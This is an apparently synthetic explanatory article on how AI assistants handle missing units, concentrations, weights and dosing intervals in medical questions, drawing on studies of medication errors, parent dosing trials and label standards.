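# How Language Models Should Handle Unclear Quantities and Units in High-Stakes Answers

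## What is an underspecified quantity, and when does the missing part matter?

Someone with diabetes might ask an AI assistant, "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" The question has no safe answer as written, because the number has no unit and two units are in common use. American meters show milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Meters in most other countries show millimoles per litre (mmol/L), a measure of the number of molecules rather than their weight. A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 milligrams, so 1 mmol/L is about 180 mg per litre, or 18 mg/dL. The usual way to convert mmol/L to mg/dL is therefore to multiply by 18.

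A blood sugar of 25 mg/dL is dangerously low. Clinicians call anything under 70 mg/dL low and want immediate action under 54. A person at 25 mg/dL may already be confused or close to passing out, and needs sugar at once. A blood sugar of 25 mmol/L is about 450 mg/dL (25 × 18), which is dangerously high, and the person needs urgent medical advice and probably insulin and fluids. Sugar would raise the second person's level further, and insulin could kill the first. Hussain and Grundy (2025) got both interpretations of 25 from different versions of ChatGPT in *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models*.

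"My blood sugar is 100" also leaves out the unit, but the omission does no harm here. 100 mg/dL (5.6 mmol/L) is an ordinary result. 100 mmol/L would be 1,800 mg/dL, and home meters commonly show "HI" instead of a number above 600 mg/dL (33.3 mmol/L). Only mg/dL is plausible, so an assistant doesn't need to ask for the unit.

People leave out similar details when they ask about doses, test results and concentrations, such as the strength of the product, the child's weight or the time of the last dose. A language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not the missing detail matters, but it is difficult to tell when it does.

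### What a usable quantity contains

A dose a parent can give, or a reading a doctor can act on, has up to seven parts: a number, a unit, a substance in a particular formulation, a concentration, a basis (per dose, per day, per kilogram), a time and a person. A blood glucose reading needs fewer parts than an injection.

*Diabetes mellitus in childhood and adolescence (Update 2026)* (2026), German-language guidance for doctors, specifies nearly every part of the dose for treating severe low blood sugar in hospital, which is 2–3 mL of 10% glucose per kilogram of body weight, given into a vein. A 20 kg child gets 40–60 mL, which contains 4–6 g of glucose because 10% means 10 g per 100 mL.

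If the concentration is missing, someone who uses a 50% solution gives the same child 20–30 g of glucose, five times too much. Hospitals do use the stronger solution; *Clinically significant hypoglycaemia in hospitalised adults*, a British study, counted 31 uses of it among 460 episodes that staff treated with intravenous dextrose (another name for glucose). If the basis is missing instead, so that "2–3 mL per kilogram" becomes "2–3 mL", the child gets a twentieth of the dose.

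The right dose can also depend on the formulation. For glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose, the German guidance recommends 3 mg as a nasal spray but 0.5–1 mg as an injection. "How much glucagon do I give?" therefore has two answers, and anyone who injects the nasal dose gives three to six times too much.

An amount can be underspecified because it doesn't say who it is for, which matters when a parent gets advice meant for adults. In *Natural Language AI Models and Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a hospital diabetes team reviewed ChatGPT's answers and found no mention that the carbohydrate needed to treat low blood glucose depends on the child's weight. Fifteen grams, the standard adult amount, would send a 20 kg child's glucose too high afterwards.

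A quantity can lack a time, a unit or the number itself. "Is 8 all right?" lacks a time, even when the unit is plainly mmol/L. *Testing your blood glucose*, from another meter's manual, gives the normal range as 3.9–5.8 mmol/L before breakfast and up to 8.9 an hour after a meal, so 8 is too high before breakfast but fine an hour after a meal. With medicines, the time that matters is usually the time since the last dose, and nobody can answer "Can I take two more paracetamol?" without it. The number 25 lacks a unit. A person may also leave out the number and write only "my meter shows HI", which gives a lower limit for the reading but no figure.

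### Ambiguous or underspecified?

Researchers distinguish between ambiguous and underspecified questions. An ambiguous question can be read in more than one way. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026), a study of an assistant for people who wear a continuous glucose sensor, gives the example "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" The person might be asking for the day's average, the sharp drop at three in the afternoon, or a graph. The assistant has all the glucose data but can't tell which answer the person wants. An underspecified question has a clear intent but leaves out information needed to answer it. For example, the answer to "How much of this syrup do I give my daughter?" depends on her weight and the strength of the syrup.

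Li, Kim and Wang (2025) make the difference between ambiguity and underspecification precise in *QuestBench*, a set of test problems for language models, by splitting the work into two stages. The model first turns the words into a problem with variables, constraints that link them and a target variable, then solves for the target. Ambiguity arises at the first stage, when the words yield several possible problems, each with its own answer. Underspecification arises at the second, when there is one problem but the known values and constraints don't determine the target. In their toy example, Janet had some eggs and ate one. The number left is y = x − 1, where x is the number she started with, so the model can't find y without knowing x.

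A missing unit can count as either ambiguity or underspecification. "25" can be an expression with two readings, each of which leads to a complete answer, or part of a clear question in which one variable, the unit, is blank. Linguists don't seem to insist on a strict distinction. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) treats underspecification as a generalisation of ambiguity and notes that writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

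Whether a bare 25 is called ambiguous or underspecified makes no difference to the person holding the meter, but it may affect whether a model notices the gap. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas underspecification gives no such sign. A bare 25 is hard to classify on this account because it has two readings, but neither is visible in the text.

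Evidence is mixed on whether ambiguous or missing details do more damage, and it comes from AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents' success fell further when details were left out than when they were ambiguous. But Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *LHAW* that vague wording such as "the file" could be especially hard, because agents made confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail sometimes let them notice that something was missing. A number without its unit is probably closer to "the file", because the sentence still looks complete.

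### When a missing value decides the answer

Most of what a question leaves out doesn't affect the answer. A hidden parameter is an unstated value that does, such as the unit, concentration, body weight, formulation or time of the last dose. It is a decisive value only if its plausible settings lead to different safe actions. A case is determinable if no plausible combination of the missing values would change the decision.

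*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for whether the missing part matters, built for clinical scores. In such a score, a doctor adds up points for each finding and acts if the total reaches a threshold, θ. When some findings are unknown, the lowest possible total, L, comes from giving each missing item its fewest points, and the highest, H, from giving each its most. The case is determinable if L ≥ θ or H < θ, because then every possible total falls on the same side of the threshold. If L < θ ≤ H, the missing findings could still change the decision.

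The worked example is CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over count one point each, an earlier stroke or mini-stroke counts two, and a total of 2 or more means high risk. An 80-year-old patient with heart failure already has 2 points, so the answer is "high risk" whatever the other three items are. Another patient has high blood pressure, no heart failure and no diabetes, but their age and stroke history are unknown. Their total could be anything from 1 to 4, so the doctor can't tell whether they are at high risk, despite knowing three of the five items rather than two. The amount of information in a question is therefore a poor guide to whether there is enough to answer it.

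The same test separates the two blood sugar questions. For a reading of 25, the lowest plausible value is 25 mg/dL and the highest is 450 mg/dL, and the 70 mg/dL threshold for low blood sugar lies between them. A reading of 100 has only one plausible value. The test also works for body weight. A conscious adult with low blood sugar can generally take 15 g of carbohydrate whether they weigh 55 kg or 95 kg, so their weight isn't decisive, though a small child's weight is.

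Whether an answer is determinable depends on the decision, though, and one question can involve several decisions. "Is a blood sugar of 25 an emergency?" is determinable because the answer is yes in either unit, but the answer to "Should I eat something sugary?" depends on the unit. An assistant can therefore say that the person needs help before it can say what they should eat.

This example also shows that checking only the two ends can fail. If the missing value can take a whole range, and very low and very high results both call for urgent help but middle results do not, the two ends give the same answer even though a value between them could give a different one. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an answer as known only if every possible setting of the missing values gives that answer. Comparing the lowest and highest results works when the decision changes at a single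 limit.

Sometimes the answer depends on several missing values together. The syrup question needs the daughter's weight, the syrup's strength, and the time of her last dose if there was one. Huang and colleagues measure this as the smallest number of values certain to settle the answer, and they note that a particular case may need fewer. If the daughter had a full dose an hour ago, the answer is "not yet", whatever her weight.

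Much depends on which settings count as plausible. The meter in *Testing your blood glucose* shows "Lo" for anything below 40 mg/dL, so a 25 on its screen can only be mmol/L. Other home meters measure down to 20 or even 10 mg/dL, and on those a 25 could be either. The meter model is therefore a hidden parameter too, and most people would never think to mention it. Context can also settle the unit. In DiabetesTeam's *What Do I Do When Level Is 14*, a forum member in New Zealand asks about a level of 14 without giving a unit. The country points to mmol/L, and so does an earlier reading of 7.2, which no ordinary home meter would show in mg/dL. An assistant that receives only "my level is 14" has neither clue. It will be guessing if it counts too few settings as plausible, and if it counts too many, it will question people about everything, even whether they mistyped 10.0 as 100.

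Pu and colleagues run agents on the incomplete task several times instead of listing plausible values. A gap is "outcome-critical" if the agents always fail, "divergent" if their results vary, and "benign" if they reliably fill it in and succeed. This is a sensible way to sort office and programming tasks, but it is too lenient for doses because it measures whether the agents' guess matches the detail the researchers removed. An assistant that always assumed mg/dL would pass every trial built on American readings and then misinterpret a reading from a user in Sydney. A correct answer is also weak evidence that nothing decisive was missing, because guesses succeed more often than one might expect. Huang and colleagues gave a fairly small model multiple-choice medical cases with much of the information withheld, and it still got 58–69% right, compared with 86–91% when it had all the information.

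### Four responses and the silent default

When a value is missing, an assistant can ask the user a clarifying question, either before answering or along with an answer. It can make a stated assumption, choosing a value and telling the user what it is so they can correct it. It can give a conditional answer, with the result for each plausible value. Or it can decline to answer and refer the user elsewhere. All four are alternatives to the silent default, where the model assumes a value without telling the user.

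| Response | A reply to "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" |
|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Does your meter show mg/dL or mmol/L?" |
| Stated assumption | "I'm taking this as 25 mmol/L, which is dangerously high and needs urgent medical help, but tell me at once if your meter shows mg/dL, because then you need sugar." |
| Conditional answer | "If your meter shows mg/dL this is dangerously low, so take fast-acting sugar now and get help; if it shows mmol/L it is dangerously high, so avoid sugar and get urgent medical help." |
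| Declining | "I can't advise on this reading, so please call your local emergency number now." |
| Silent default | "Your blood sugar is dangerously low, so take 15 g of glucose and test again in 15 minutes." |

The right response depends on how much effort asking takes and how much harm a wrong guess would do. The user can usually find a missing unit within seconds. Roche's *Blood Glucose Meter User's Manual* (2024) directs owners to the label on the back of the meter for the unit and warns that using the wrong unit "may lead to improper therapy".

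The silent default in the table is good advice for anyone whose meter shows mg/dL. It differs from a stated assumption only in that the user can't see it and so has no reason to check the label. With a reading of 100 this hardly matters, and it's fine for an assistant to assume mg/dL without saying so.

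## How do unclear units and quantities lead to medication harm?

In November 1876, *Measures and Their Equivalents*, a short note for doctors, reported that a child had died of an opium overdose. The prescription called for "teaspoonful" doses, but the family used a larger teaspoon than the prescriber had in mind, and the child got three times the intended amount.

Many medication errors since then have had the same cause. One person omits part of a quantity or writes it unclearly, and someone else fills it in with an unstated assumption. Doctors, pharmacists, nurses and parents have all done this, and their mistakes are the best available guide to which missing details are dangerous and how far off a dose can be.

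### Misread abbreviations and decimal points

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American organisation that collects reports of medication errors, publishes a list of abbreviations and dose formats that people have misread (ISMP, 2024). The list includes "U" for units, which a reader can mistake for a zero or a 4, so that "4U" becomes 40 and "4u" becomes 44. "U" can also look like "cc", an old abbreviation for millilitres, and then the patient gets 4 mL instead of 4 units. Ordinary insulin contains 100 units per mL, so 4 mL would deliver 400 units, a hundred times the intended dose.

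The microgram sign is even more dangerous on paper. Reading "µg" as "mg" multiplies the dose by 1,000, and reading "ng" (nanograms) as "mg" multiplies it by a million. Missing a decimal point causes a tenfold error, turning ".5 mg" into 5 mg or "1.0 mg" into 10 mg. ISMP therefore recommends a zero before the decimal point in doses below 1 and no decimal point or zero after a whole number. Without a space, the "m" in "10mg" can be mistaken for one or two zeros, and readers have taken "propranolol20 mg" for 120 mg because the drug's name ends in the letter l.

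Some of these hazards arise mainly in handwriting, and ISMP marks those entries. It does not mark "U", "µg" or the two decimal formats. A language model that receives typed text is unlikely to mistake a U for a zero, but the user may have misread the label before typing the number, and may misread the model's answer. Typed numbers can also be ambiguous because some countries use a comma as the decimal point, so "1,500 mg" from a user in Germany could mean one and a half milligrams. For this reason, ISMP recommends commas in large numbers only for the United States.

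A misplaced decimal point can cause a fatal overdose. Contemporary Pediatrics describes a two-month-old boy with heart failure who died after such an error led to ten times the intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug. As Gideon Koren, a Toronto paediatrician, explains in HealthDay's *Drug Errors Common in Kids*, babies are especially at risk because their doses are so small, often a fraction of a milligram, that ten times the right amount may still look reasonable. His team counted 20 errors of tenfold or more at the city's Hospital for Sick Children over seven months of 2000. Staff caught 15, and the other five reached the patient.

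Doherty and McDonnell reviewed five years of incident reports at a children's hospital and found 252 tenfold errors, of which 22 harmed a patient, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012). The drugs most often involved were morphine and heparin (a blood thinner). Almost 30% of the errors were underdoses that would have given the child a tenth of the intended dose. The main causes were arithmetic mistakes and wrongly programmed pumps, many of which have the zero, decimal point and "enter" keys close together. Computerised ordering gave only partial protection, since the number of these errors it failed to block was almost as high as the number paper ordering had helped to cause.

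### Milligrams, millilitres and syringe units

A dose in milligrams is the amount of drug the patient needs, but a parent giving liquid medicine has to measure a volume. The volume is the dose divided by the product's concentration, so the parent needs to know both. The National Council for Prescription Drug Programs (NCPDP, 2021), which sets American standards for pharmacy data, says this conversion can lead to fatal errors.

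If someone gives the intended number of milligrams as millilitres, the dose is wrong by a factor equal to the concentration in mg/mL. For example, American pharmacies sell morphine solution at 2 mg/mL and at 20 mg/mL. A patient who should take 5 mg but swallows 5 mL gets 10 mg from the weaker solution and 100 mg from the stronger one. Adrenaline labels have traditionally given the strength as a ratio, which is even easier to get wrong because the larger number is the weaker product. A 1:1,000 solution contains 1 mg/mL, and a 1:10,000 solution contains 0.1 mg/mL.

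Insulin syringes add another unit, which is an amount of insulin. On a U-100 syringe, made for insulin at 100 units per mL, each unit mark is also a volume of 0.01 mL. The marks match the number of units of insulin only when the syringe holds U-100 insulin. Concentrated insulin can have 500 units per mL, so anyone who draws it up to the "50" mark on a U-100 syringe has 250 units. If the syringe holds another drug, the marks measure only volume.

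This happened with compounded versions of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. The approved injections come in pens that deliver a dose set in milligrams. Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines, also supplied the drug in vials, and many of the patients had little experience injecting themselves. The concentration varied between pharmacies and sometimes within one pharmacy. The instructions, if there were any, might be in "units". A dose of 0.25 mg is 5 units from a vial at 5 mg/mL, 10 units at 2.5 mg/mL and 25 units at 1 mg/mL.

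The US Food and Drug Administration issued an alert about these products on 26 July 2024 (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2024). Most of the reports behind the alert described patients who drew up too much from a vial and took 5 to 20 times the intended dose. Several patients injected 50 units when the instruction was 5. Some patients needed hospital treatment, and the reported effects included vomiting, fainting, dehydration and acute pancreatitis. Semaglutide's half-life is about a week, so an overdose takes a long time to wear off.

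Health professionals made the same mistakes. One prescriber intended a dose of 0.25 mg, which was 5 units, but wrote 25 units. Another wrote 20 units instead of 2, and three patients took ten times the intended dose. A patient who was also a health professional recalculated their own dose and got it wrong by a factor of ten. The FDA doesn't explain the first error, but 25 units would have been correct for a 1 mg/mL vial, so the prescriber may have assumed that concentration.

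Another patient in the alert couldn't get clear instructions from the telemedicine company that had prescribed the drug, searched online for advice and took five times the intended dose. Someone in that position today might well ask an AI assistant "How many units is 0.25 mg?" The assistant can't answer without knowing the concentration on the vial, even though the question looks like a simple conversion.

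### Household spoons

A medical teaspoon is 5 mL and a tablespoon is 15 mL, so confusing the two changes the dose threefold, and confusing teaspoons with millilitres changes it fivefold. Kitchen spoons add further error because their sizes vary. *Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka* reports that over 93% of spoons from homes in one community held less than the standard volume, so the usual result there would be too little medicine rather than an overdose.

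*Unit of measurement used and parent medication dosing errors* (Yin, Dreyer and colleagues, 2014) provides the most detailed evidence on how units affect parents' dosing. The study enrolled 287 English- or Spanish-speaking parents whose children had been prescribed a liquid medicine in one of two New York City emergency departments. The children were under nine and averaged three and a half years old, as 2 Minute Medicine reports. Researchers phoned the parents within two weeks of the end of treatment and wrote down the dose, with its unit, exactly as each parent stated it. Within eight weeks of the end of treatment, the parents came back and showed how they had measured the dose.

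This gave the team two comparisons. They checked the amount measured against the dose the parent had stated (the intended dose) and against the dose in the hospital record (the prescribed dose). A difference of more than 20% counted as an error. By that standard, 39.4% of parents mismeasured the intended dose and 41.1% the prescribed one. Parents who thought in spoons did worse than those who used only millilitres:

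| Type of error | Teaspoon or tablespoon users | Millilitre-only users | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the intended dose | 42.5% | 27.6% | 2.3 (1.2–4.4) |
| Against the prescribed dose | 45.1% | 31.4% | 1.9 (1.03–3.5) |

Going from 27.6% to 42.5% makes an error about one and a half times as likely, even though it roughly doubles the odds. Parents weren't assigned their units at random, so spoon users may have differed in other ways, although the odds ratios adjust for language, education, health literacy and several other factors. The lower end of the second interval, 1.03, is very close to 1, which would mean no effect. After a delay of up to eight weeks, some parents may have misremembered what they did.

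Kitchen spoons explain only part of the difference. About 31% of parents who used spoon units measured with a kitchen spoon or something similar, compared with 1% of those who used millilitres. But NICHD's *Spoon measurements contribute to many child drug-dosing errors* reports Yin's statement that teaspoon users made more errors even when they had a proper measuring tool. The link between spoon units and errors was stronger among parents with low health literacy and those who didn't speak English.

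More than a quarter of the millilitre-only parents still mismeasured the dose they intended to give, so even a parent who gets a correct answer in the right unit may measure the wrong dose. And 31.7% of all parents were wrong about what the doctor had prescribed, according to Healio's *Teaspoon, tablespoon units linked to higher odds for dosage error* (2014), so an assistant that asks a parent for the prescribed dose may get a confident wrong answer.

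In the same study, the prescription and the bottle label used different units nearly 37% of the time. When the doctor wrote only millilitres, half of the labels gave only teaspoons, and about 42% kept to millilitres. Parents also changed the units, and 45% of those with a millilitre prescription used some other unit. A dose could therefore be converted twice between the doctor and the child.

A study of 649 liquid prescriptions for children, from four Philadelphia pharmacies in 2012, found a smaller shift in the same direction. NEJM Clinician gives the shares:

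| Unit | Doctors' prescriptions | Pharmacy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Millilitres | 68% | 62% |
| Teaspoons | 24% | 29% |
| Both | 1% | 10% |

These totals may hide some changes, since a switch from millilitres to teaspoons on one label cancels out the opposite switch on another. The figures also predate the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2015 recommendation to use only millilitres, as Healio's *Dosing errors persist in liquid medication for children* (2016) points out.

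According to NCPDP, pharmacists who replace a clear unit with a less clear one are often trying to help, because they believe that families find teaspoons easier. In one of its cases, a pharmacist typed "4 cc (4/5 teaspoon)" on a label. The parents didn't know what "cc" meant and read the fraction as 4.5 teaspoons, so the child got 22.5 mL three times a day instead of 4 mL. Some pharmacy systems also silently default to teaspoons when someone selects a liquid medicine, and busy staff forget to change the unit back. NCPDP describes another child who took 3.5 teaspoons of an antibiotic instead of 3.5 mL, five times the intended dose, for three days.

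### Pounds recorded as kilograms

Doctors calculate many children's doses from body weight in kilograms, but American families usually know their weight in pounds. A kilogram is 2.2 pounds, so recording a weight in pounds as kilograms more than doubles the dose. Grissinger analysed 1,291 reports of weight-related errors that Pennsylvania's healthcare facilities submitted between December 2008 and November 2015. Confusion between pounds and kilograms accounted for 300 of them. About three-quarters of the 1,291 errors reached the patient, but few appear to have caused lasting harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *Pennsylvania hospitals urged to weigh patients in kilograms to curb medicine errors* reports 11 cases of harm, including one error that contributed to a death.

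The number may be low partly because hospital staff can see the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, which collects the reports, notes that clinicians often spot the mistake because the recorded weight doesn't fit the person in front of them, though it considers this an inadequate safeguard. An AI assistant in a text conversation can't see the patient. If a parent writes "she weighs 44", the child could be a six-year-old of 44 pounds (20 kg) or a twelve-year-old of 44 kg. Knowing her age would help a lot, but the parent may not mention it.

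### Per dose, per day or per week

A reader can get a dose's number and unit right and still mistake a daily total for a single dose. Suppose a guideline recommends 60 mg per kilogram per day, split into three doses. A 20 kg child should get 1,200 mg a day, or 400 mg per dose. If the reader misses "per day" and gives 1,200 mg three times, the child gets 3,600 mg, three times the intended amount. Giving the daily total at each dose multiplies the day's intake by the number of doses.

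Methotrexate is the classic case of a mistaken dosing interval. People with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take it once a week, and anyone who takes the weekly dose every day gets seven times the intended amount of a drug that can shut down the bone marrow. Patients have died from this mistake. The question "I'm on 15 mg of methotrexate, is that normal?" can't be answered without knowing the interval, because 15 mg a week is an ordinary dose for arthritis but 15 mg a day is a medical emergency.

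Abbreviations on the ISMP list cause similar confusion. "TIW" means three times a week, but some readers have taken it to mean three times a day, which is also a sevenfold error. "QOD" means every other day, and a reader who mistakes it for "qid", four times a day, gives eight times the intended amount. Readers have also taken "qhs", nightly at bedtime, to mean every hour.

### What counts and reports can show

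Voluntary reports are a poor basis for ranking these mechanisms by frequency. They show that an error can happen and often how it happened, but they leave out errors that nobody noticed or chose to report, and they usually come without a count of the doses that went right. Every item on the list comes from voluntary reports, as ISMP acknowledges, so the inclusion of "U" is good evidence that it is dangerous but not evidence of how often it causes errors. Hospitals also differ in how willingly they report. *Evaluation of Medication Error Incident Reports at a Tertiary Care Hospital* (Aseeri, Banasser and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the variation to safety culture, so a hospital with many reports may simply be more open about its mistakes.

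The same caution applies to the semaglutide figures. By 31 May 2026 the FDA had received 990 reports of adverse events with the compounded drug, but that number covers every kind of problem, including side effects at the correct dose, and the agency can't always tell whether the drug was responsible. The number is also probably an undercount, since most compounding pharmacies have no legal duty to report to the FDA. Errors also happen with products that don't come in vials. American poison centres handled 22,966 cases involving semaglutide and related drugs from 2019 to 2025, and Drug Discovery and Development reports that most were accidental errors with approved products.

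Calls to poison centres are also the closest thing to a national count of unit confusion. NCPDP reports an average of 7,900 calls a year between 2008 and 2014 about children aged 12 or under whose carers had mixed up units, falling to 5,500 by 2018. But parents who call have noticed the mistake, and Yin told WBUR (2014) that many dosing errors go undetected. More than half of American children under 12 take medicine in a given week, so if parents mismeasure close to 40% of liquid doses, the calls capture a tiny fraction of the errors.

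Studies that check everyone are better for estimating frequency, though they measure different things. Yin and colleagues' 41% is a share of parents. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority cites a study of 1,120 patients at two institutions, in which 3.7% of medication errors were traced to missing or wrong weights. *Mapping the prevalence and nature of drug related problems among hospitalised children*, a review of British research, found a median rate of 6.5% for prescribing errors of all kinds. Doherty and McDonnell's hospital had 0.062 tenfold errors per 100 patient-days, or about one per 1,600 patient-days. This rate accounts for time spent in hospital, but it includes only errors that were voluntarily reported, so the true rate could well be higher.

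None of these figures shows how often parents make very large errors at home. A 20% threshold counts both a fivefold overdose and 6.5 mL measured for a 5 mL dose, though the smaller error will rarely matter. The best hint comes from a later trial of labels and measuring tools, in which 21% of parents measured more than double the dose at least once in nine attempts.

### Which missing details change the dose most

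The size of an error is much easier to establish than its frequency, because it follows from the units.

| Hidden parameter | Mix-up | Dose wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of mass | Nanograms taken as milligrams | 1,000,000 |
| Unit of mass | Micrograms taken as milligrams | 1,000 |
| Insulin unit | Units taken as millilitres, at 100 units per mL | 100 |
| Concentration | One adrenaline ratio taken for another | 10 or 100 |
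| Concentration | Milligrams taken as millilitres | The number of mg in each mL |
| Decimal point | Missed or misplaced by one digit | 10 |
| Interval | Weekly dose taken daily | 7 |
| Unit of volume | Millilitres taken as teaspoons | 5 |
| Basis | Daily total taken as each dose | The number of doses per day |
| Unit of volume | Teaspoons taken as tablespoons | 3 |
| Unit of body weight | Pounds taken as kilograms | 2.2 |

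Mix-ups between units of mass produce by far the largest ratios, but the largest errors are often hard to carry out. Someone who needs 100 micrograms from a 100-microgram tablet and reads the dose as 100 mg would have to swallow a thousand tablets, and would probably question the dose first. The error for body weight looks small in the table only because that row assumes a weight was given. If the weight is missing and the answer assumes a 70 kg adult, a 5 kg baby gets 14 times the correct dose.

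Concentration is probably the most dangerous of these parameters. The ratio has no fixed upper limit, the assistant can't see the label that gives the right value, and the wrong volume often looks normal. For example, the patients who injected 50 units of semaglutide instead of 5 had filled a 1 mL syringe only halfway.

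## What has reduced these errors among clinicians, pharmacists and parents?

Stating units and concentrations in one clear way, so that the reader has nothing to convert, can reduce misreadings. Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments, and it helped parents measuring syrup and, to a far greater extent, doctors measuring adrenaline. Hospitals and pharmacies also rely on people and software to catch the mistakes that get past a good label, but the evidence for those checks is more limited.

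### Labels and measuring tools for parents

Yin and colleagues found in 2014 that parents who used spoon units made more errors, but those parents had chosen their own units. The team's next study, *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools* (2016), assigned the units at random. It enrolled 2,110 parents of children aged eight or under at three American clinics and gave each parent one of five pairings of label and measuring tool. The labels stated the dose in millilitres, teaspoons or both, and the tools were marked in millilitres alone or in both units. Each parent measured nine doses in random order: 2.5, 5 and 7.5 mL with a cup, with an oral syringe marked every 0.2 mL and with one marked every 0.5 mL.

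As in the earlier study, an error meant a difference of more than 20%. By that standard, 84.4% of parents made at least one error in nine attempts, and 21.0% measured more than twice the dose at least once. The error rate per attempt was much lower. According to Healio, 25.3% of attempts were errors, and 68% of those errors were overdoses.

The measuring tool affected errors much more than the unit did. The odds of an error were 4.6 times as high with a cup as with a syringe (95% confidence interval 4.2–5.1). Citeline's *Liquid Dosing Accuracy Four-Times Better With Oral Syringes* reports errors in 43% of attempts with the cup and 16.7% with the finer syringe. The odds were only 1.2 times as high with a teaspoon-only label and a tool marked in both units as with millilitres alone on both label and tool, and the interval (1.01–1.4) almost reaches 1. Contemporary Pediatrics reports little variation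 among the five pairings of label and tool units.

The experiment may understate the harm done by teaspoon labels, because the researchers gave every parent a proper measuring tool, which parents at home have to find for themselves. Before the measuring began, the team showed each parent a label and photographs of seven tools and asked which would give the correct amount. Yin, Parker and colleagues, in *Effect of Medication Label Units of Measure on Parent Choice*, report that 27.7% of parents whose label mentioned teaspoons picked a kitchen spoon, compared with 8.3% of those whose label gave only millilitres. The kitchen spoons came first on the card, which may have inflated both figures but can't explain the gap between them. Printing "mL" beside "teaspoon" made no significant difference. An assistant that writes "5 mL (1 teaspoon)" may therefore lead some parents to use a kitchen spoon.

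A second trial, *Pictograms, Units and Dosing Tools, and Parent Medication Errors* (2017), added pictures of the dose and tools of different sizes. Its 491 parents got labels with or without a pictogram, and with either millilitres alone or both units. They measured 2, 7.5 and 10 mL with a cup, a 5 mL syringe and a 10 mL syringe. Errors were as common as before: 83.5% of parents made at least one, and 29.3% more than doubled a dose at least once. The size of the tool had the greatest effect. This table gives the odds of an error relative to the 10 mL syringe:

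| Dose | 5 mL syringe | Cup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mL | 0.3 (0.2–0.4) | 7.5 (5.7–10.0) |
| 7.5 mL | 4.0 (3.0–5.4) | 2.1 (1.5–2.9) |

For both doses, the best tool was the smallest syringe that could hold the whole amount. Parents who measured 7.5 mL with a 5 mL syringe had to fill it twice and keep count, and they did worse than when they used a cup.

Units had a stronger effect on large overdoses than on errors in general. Labels and tools with both units multiplied the odds of any error by 1.3 (1.05–1.6) and the odds of measuring more than double the dose by 2.5 (1.4–4.6). Leaving out the pictogram multiplied the odds of these large errors by 1.9 (1.1–3.3), but Yin told The Hospitalist that there was only a trend for errors in general.

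An assistant can give a parent only words, and neither trial tested words alone. *Carers' Medication Administration Errors in the Domiciliary Setting*, a review, describes a study that did. In that study, 37% of carers measured the right dose when given a prescription and spoken instructions. With a syringe and a demonstration as well, 83% did, and everyone did when the syringe had a line drawn at the correct dose. An assistant can't draw the line, but it can ask what the parent is measuring with and describe where the line should go.

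### Ratios on adrenaline ampoules

Parents whose label gives the dose in millilitres only have to find a mark on a syringe. A doctor who has a dose in milligrams and an ampoule marked "1:1,000" must first work out that the ampoule contains 1 mg/mL. *Weakened by Strengths* (Wheeler, 2007), an Oxford medical thesis, reports that a substantial minority of almost 3,000 doctors failed to convert correctly between ratios, percentages and mass per volume, and that some of their answers to written cases were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

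Wheeler then tested whether a different label would help. In a simulation, 28 doctors who seldom treated children treated a mannequin representing a five-year-old with a severe allergic reaction. The protocol on hand called for 0.12 mg of adrenaline, injected into a muscle. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got an ampoule labelled "1 mg in 1 mL", and the other half got one labelled "1 mL of 1:1,000". The contents were the same, so the correct volume was 0.12 mL for everyone. The doctors had a calculator, paper and a drug formulary. An investigator who didn't know which label each doctor had used scored the recordings.

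| | Mass per volume (14 doctors) | Ratio (14 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Dose within 10% of the protocol | 11 | 2 |
| Wrong by 10–50% | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong by more than 50% | 1 | 6 |
| Mean time to give the dose | 46 seconds | 140 seconds |

Everyone whose dose was off by more than 10% gave too much, and some gave as much as 1 mg, about eight times the correct dose. The trial was small, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

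It is less clear how often the label would matter in practice. Wheeler deliberately chose a child as the patient because he believed that many doctors know the adult dose as half a millilitre of 1:1,000 without knowing how many milligrams that is, so they could have treated an adult without doing the conversion. Real ampoules also carried both expressions at the time. The trial therefore shows how using a ratio affects someone who has to calculate with it. A user who types "1:1,000" into a chat and asks how much to draw up is in the same position.

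Teaching people to do the conversions was less promising. Wheeler found that only the most intensive teaching brought some medical students up to an acceptable standard. When he put a short course online, 36% opened it without a reminder.

The FDA's *Single Entity Injectable Drug Products* explains that a US national standard, official since 1 May 2016, bans ratios from the labels of injections with a single active ingredient. ISMP had petitioned for the change after patients received undiluted 1:1,000 adrenaline into a vein instead of the 1:10,000 solution, and some died. The new format creates a small risk of confusing epinephrine, the American name for adrenaline, with ephedrine, a different drug that doctors already prescribed in milligrams. The ratio used to help tell the two apart.

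A standard can also specify whether a dose is expressed per kilogram of body weight. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, describes a hospital that introduced electronic records and discovered that doctors could order adrenaline infusions in either micrograms per minute or micrograms per kilogram per minute. For a 70 kg patient, confusing the two changes the dose 70-fold. The hospital settled on one approach, and the site reports a lower risk of error but gives no figure.

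### Writing the calculation beside the dose

An order for "300 mg" gives a nurse little to check. If the doctor writes "15 mg/kg × 20 kg = 300 mg", the nurse can check both the dose per kilogram and the child's weight. Suppose a six-year-old weighs 44 pounds (20 kg), but someone recorded the weight as 44 kg. The order would then read "15 mg/kg × 44 kg = 660 mg", and a nurse standing next to the child could tell that 44 kg was wrong. If the order said only "660 mg", the nurse might miss the error.

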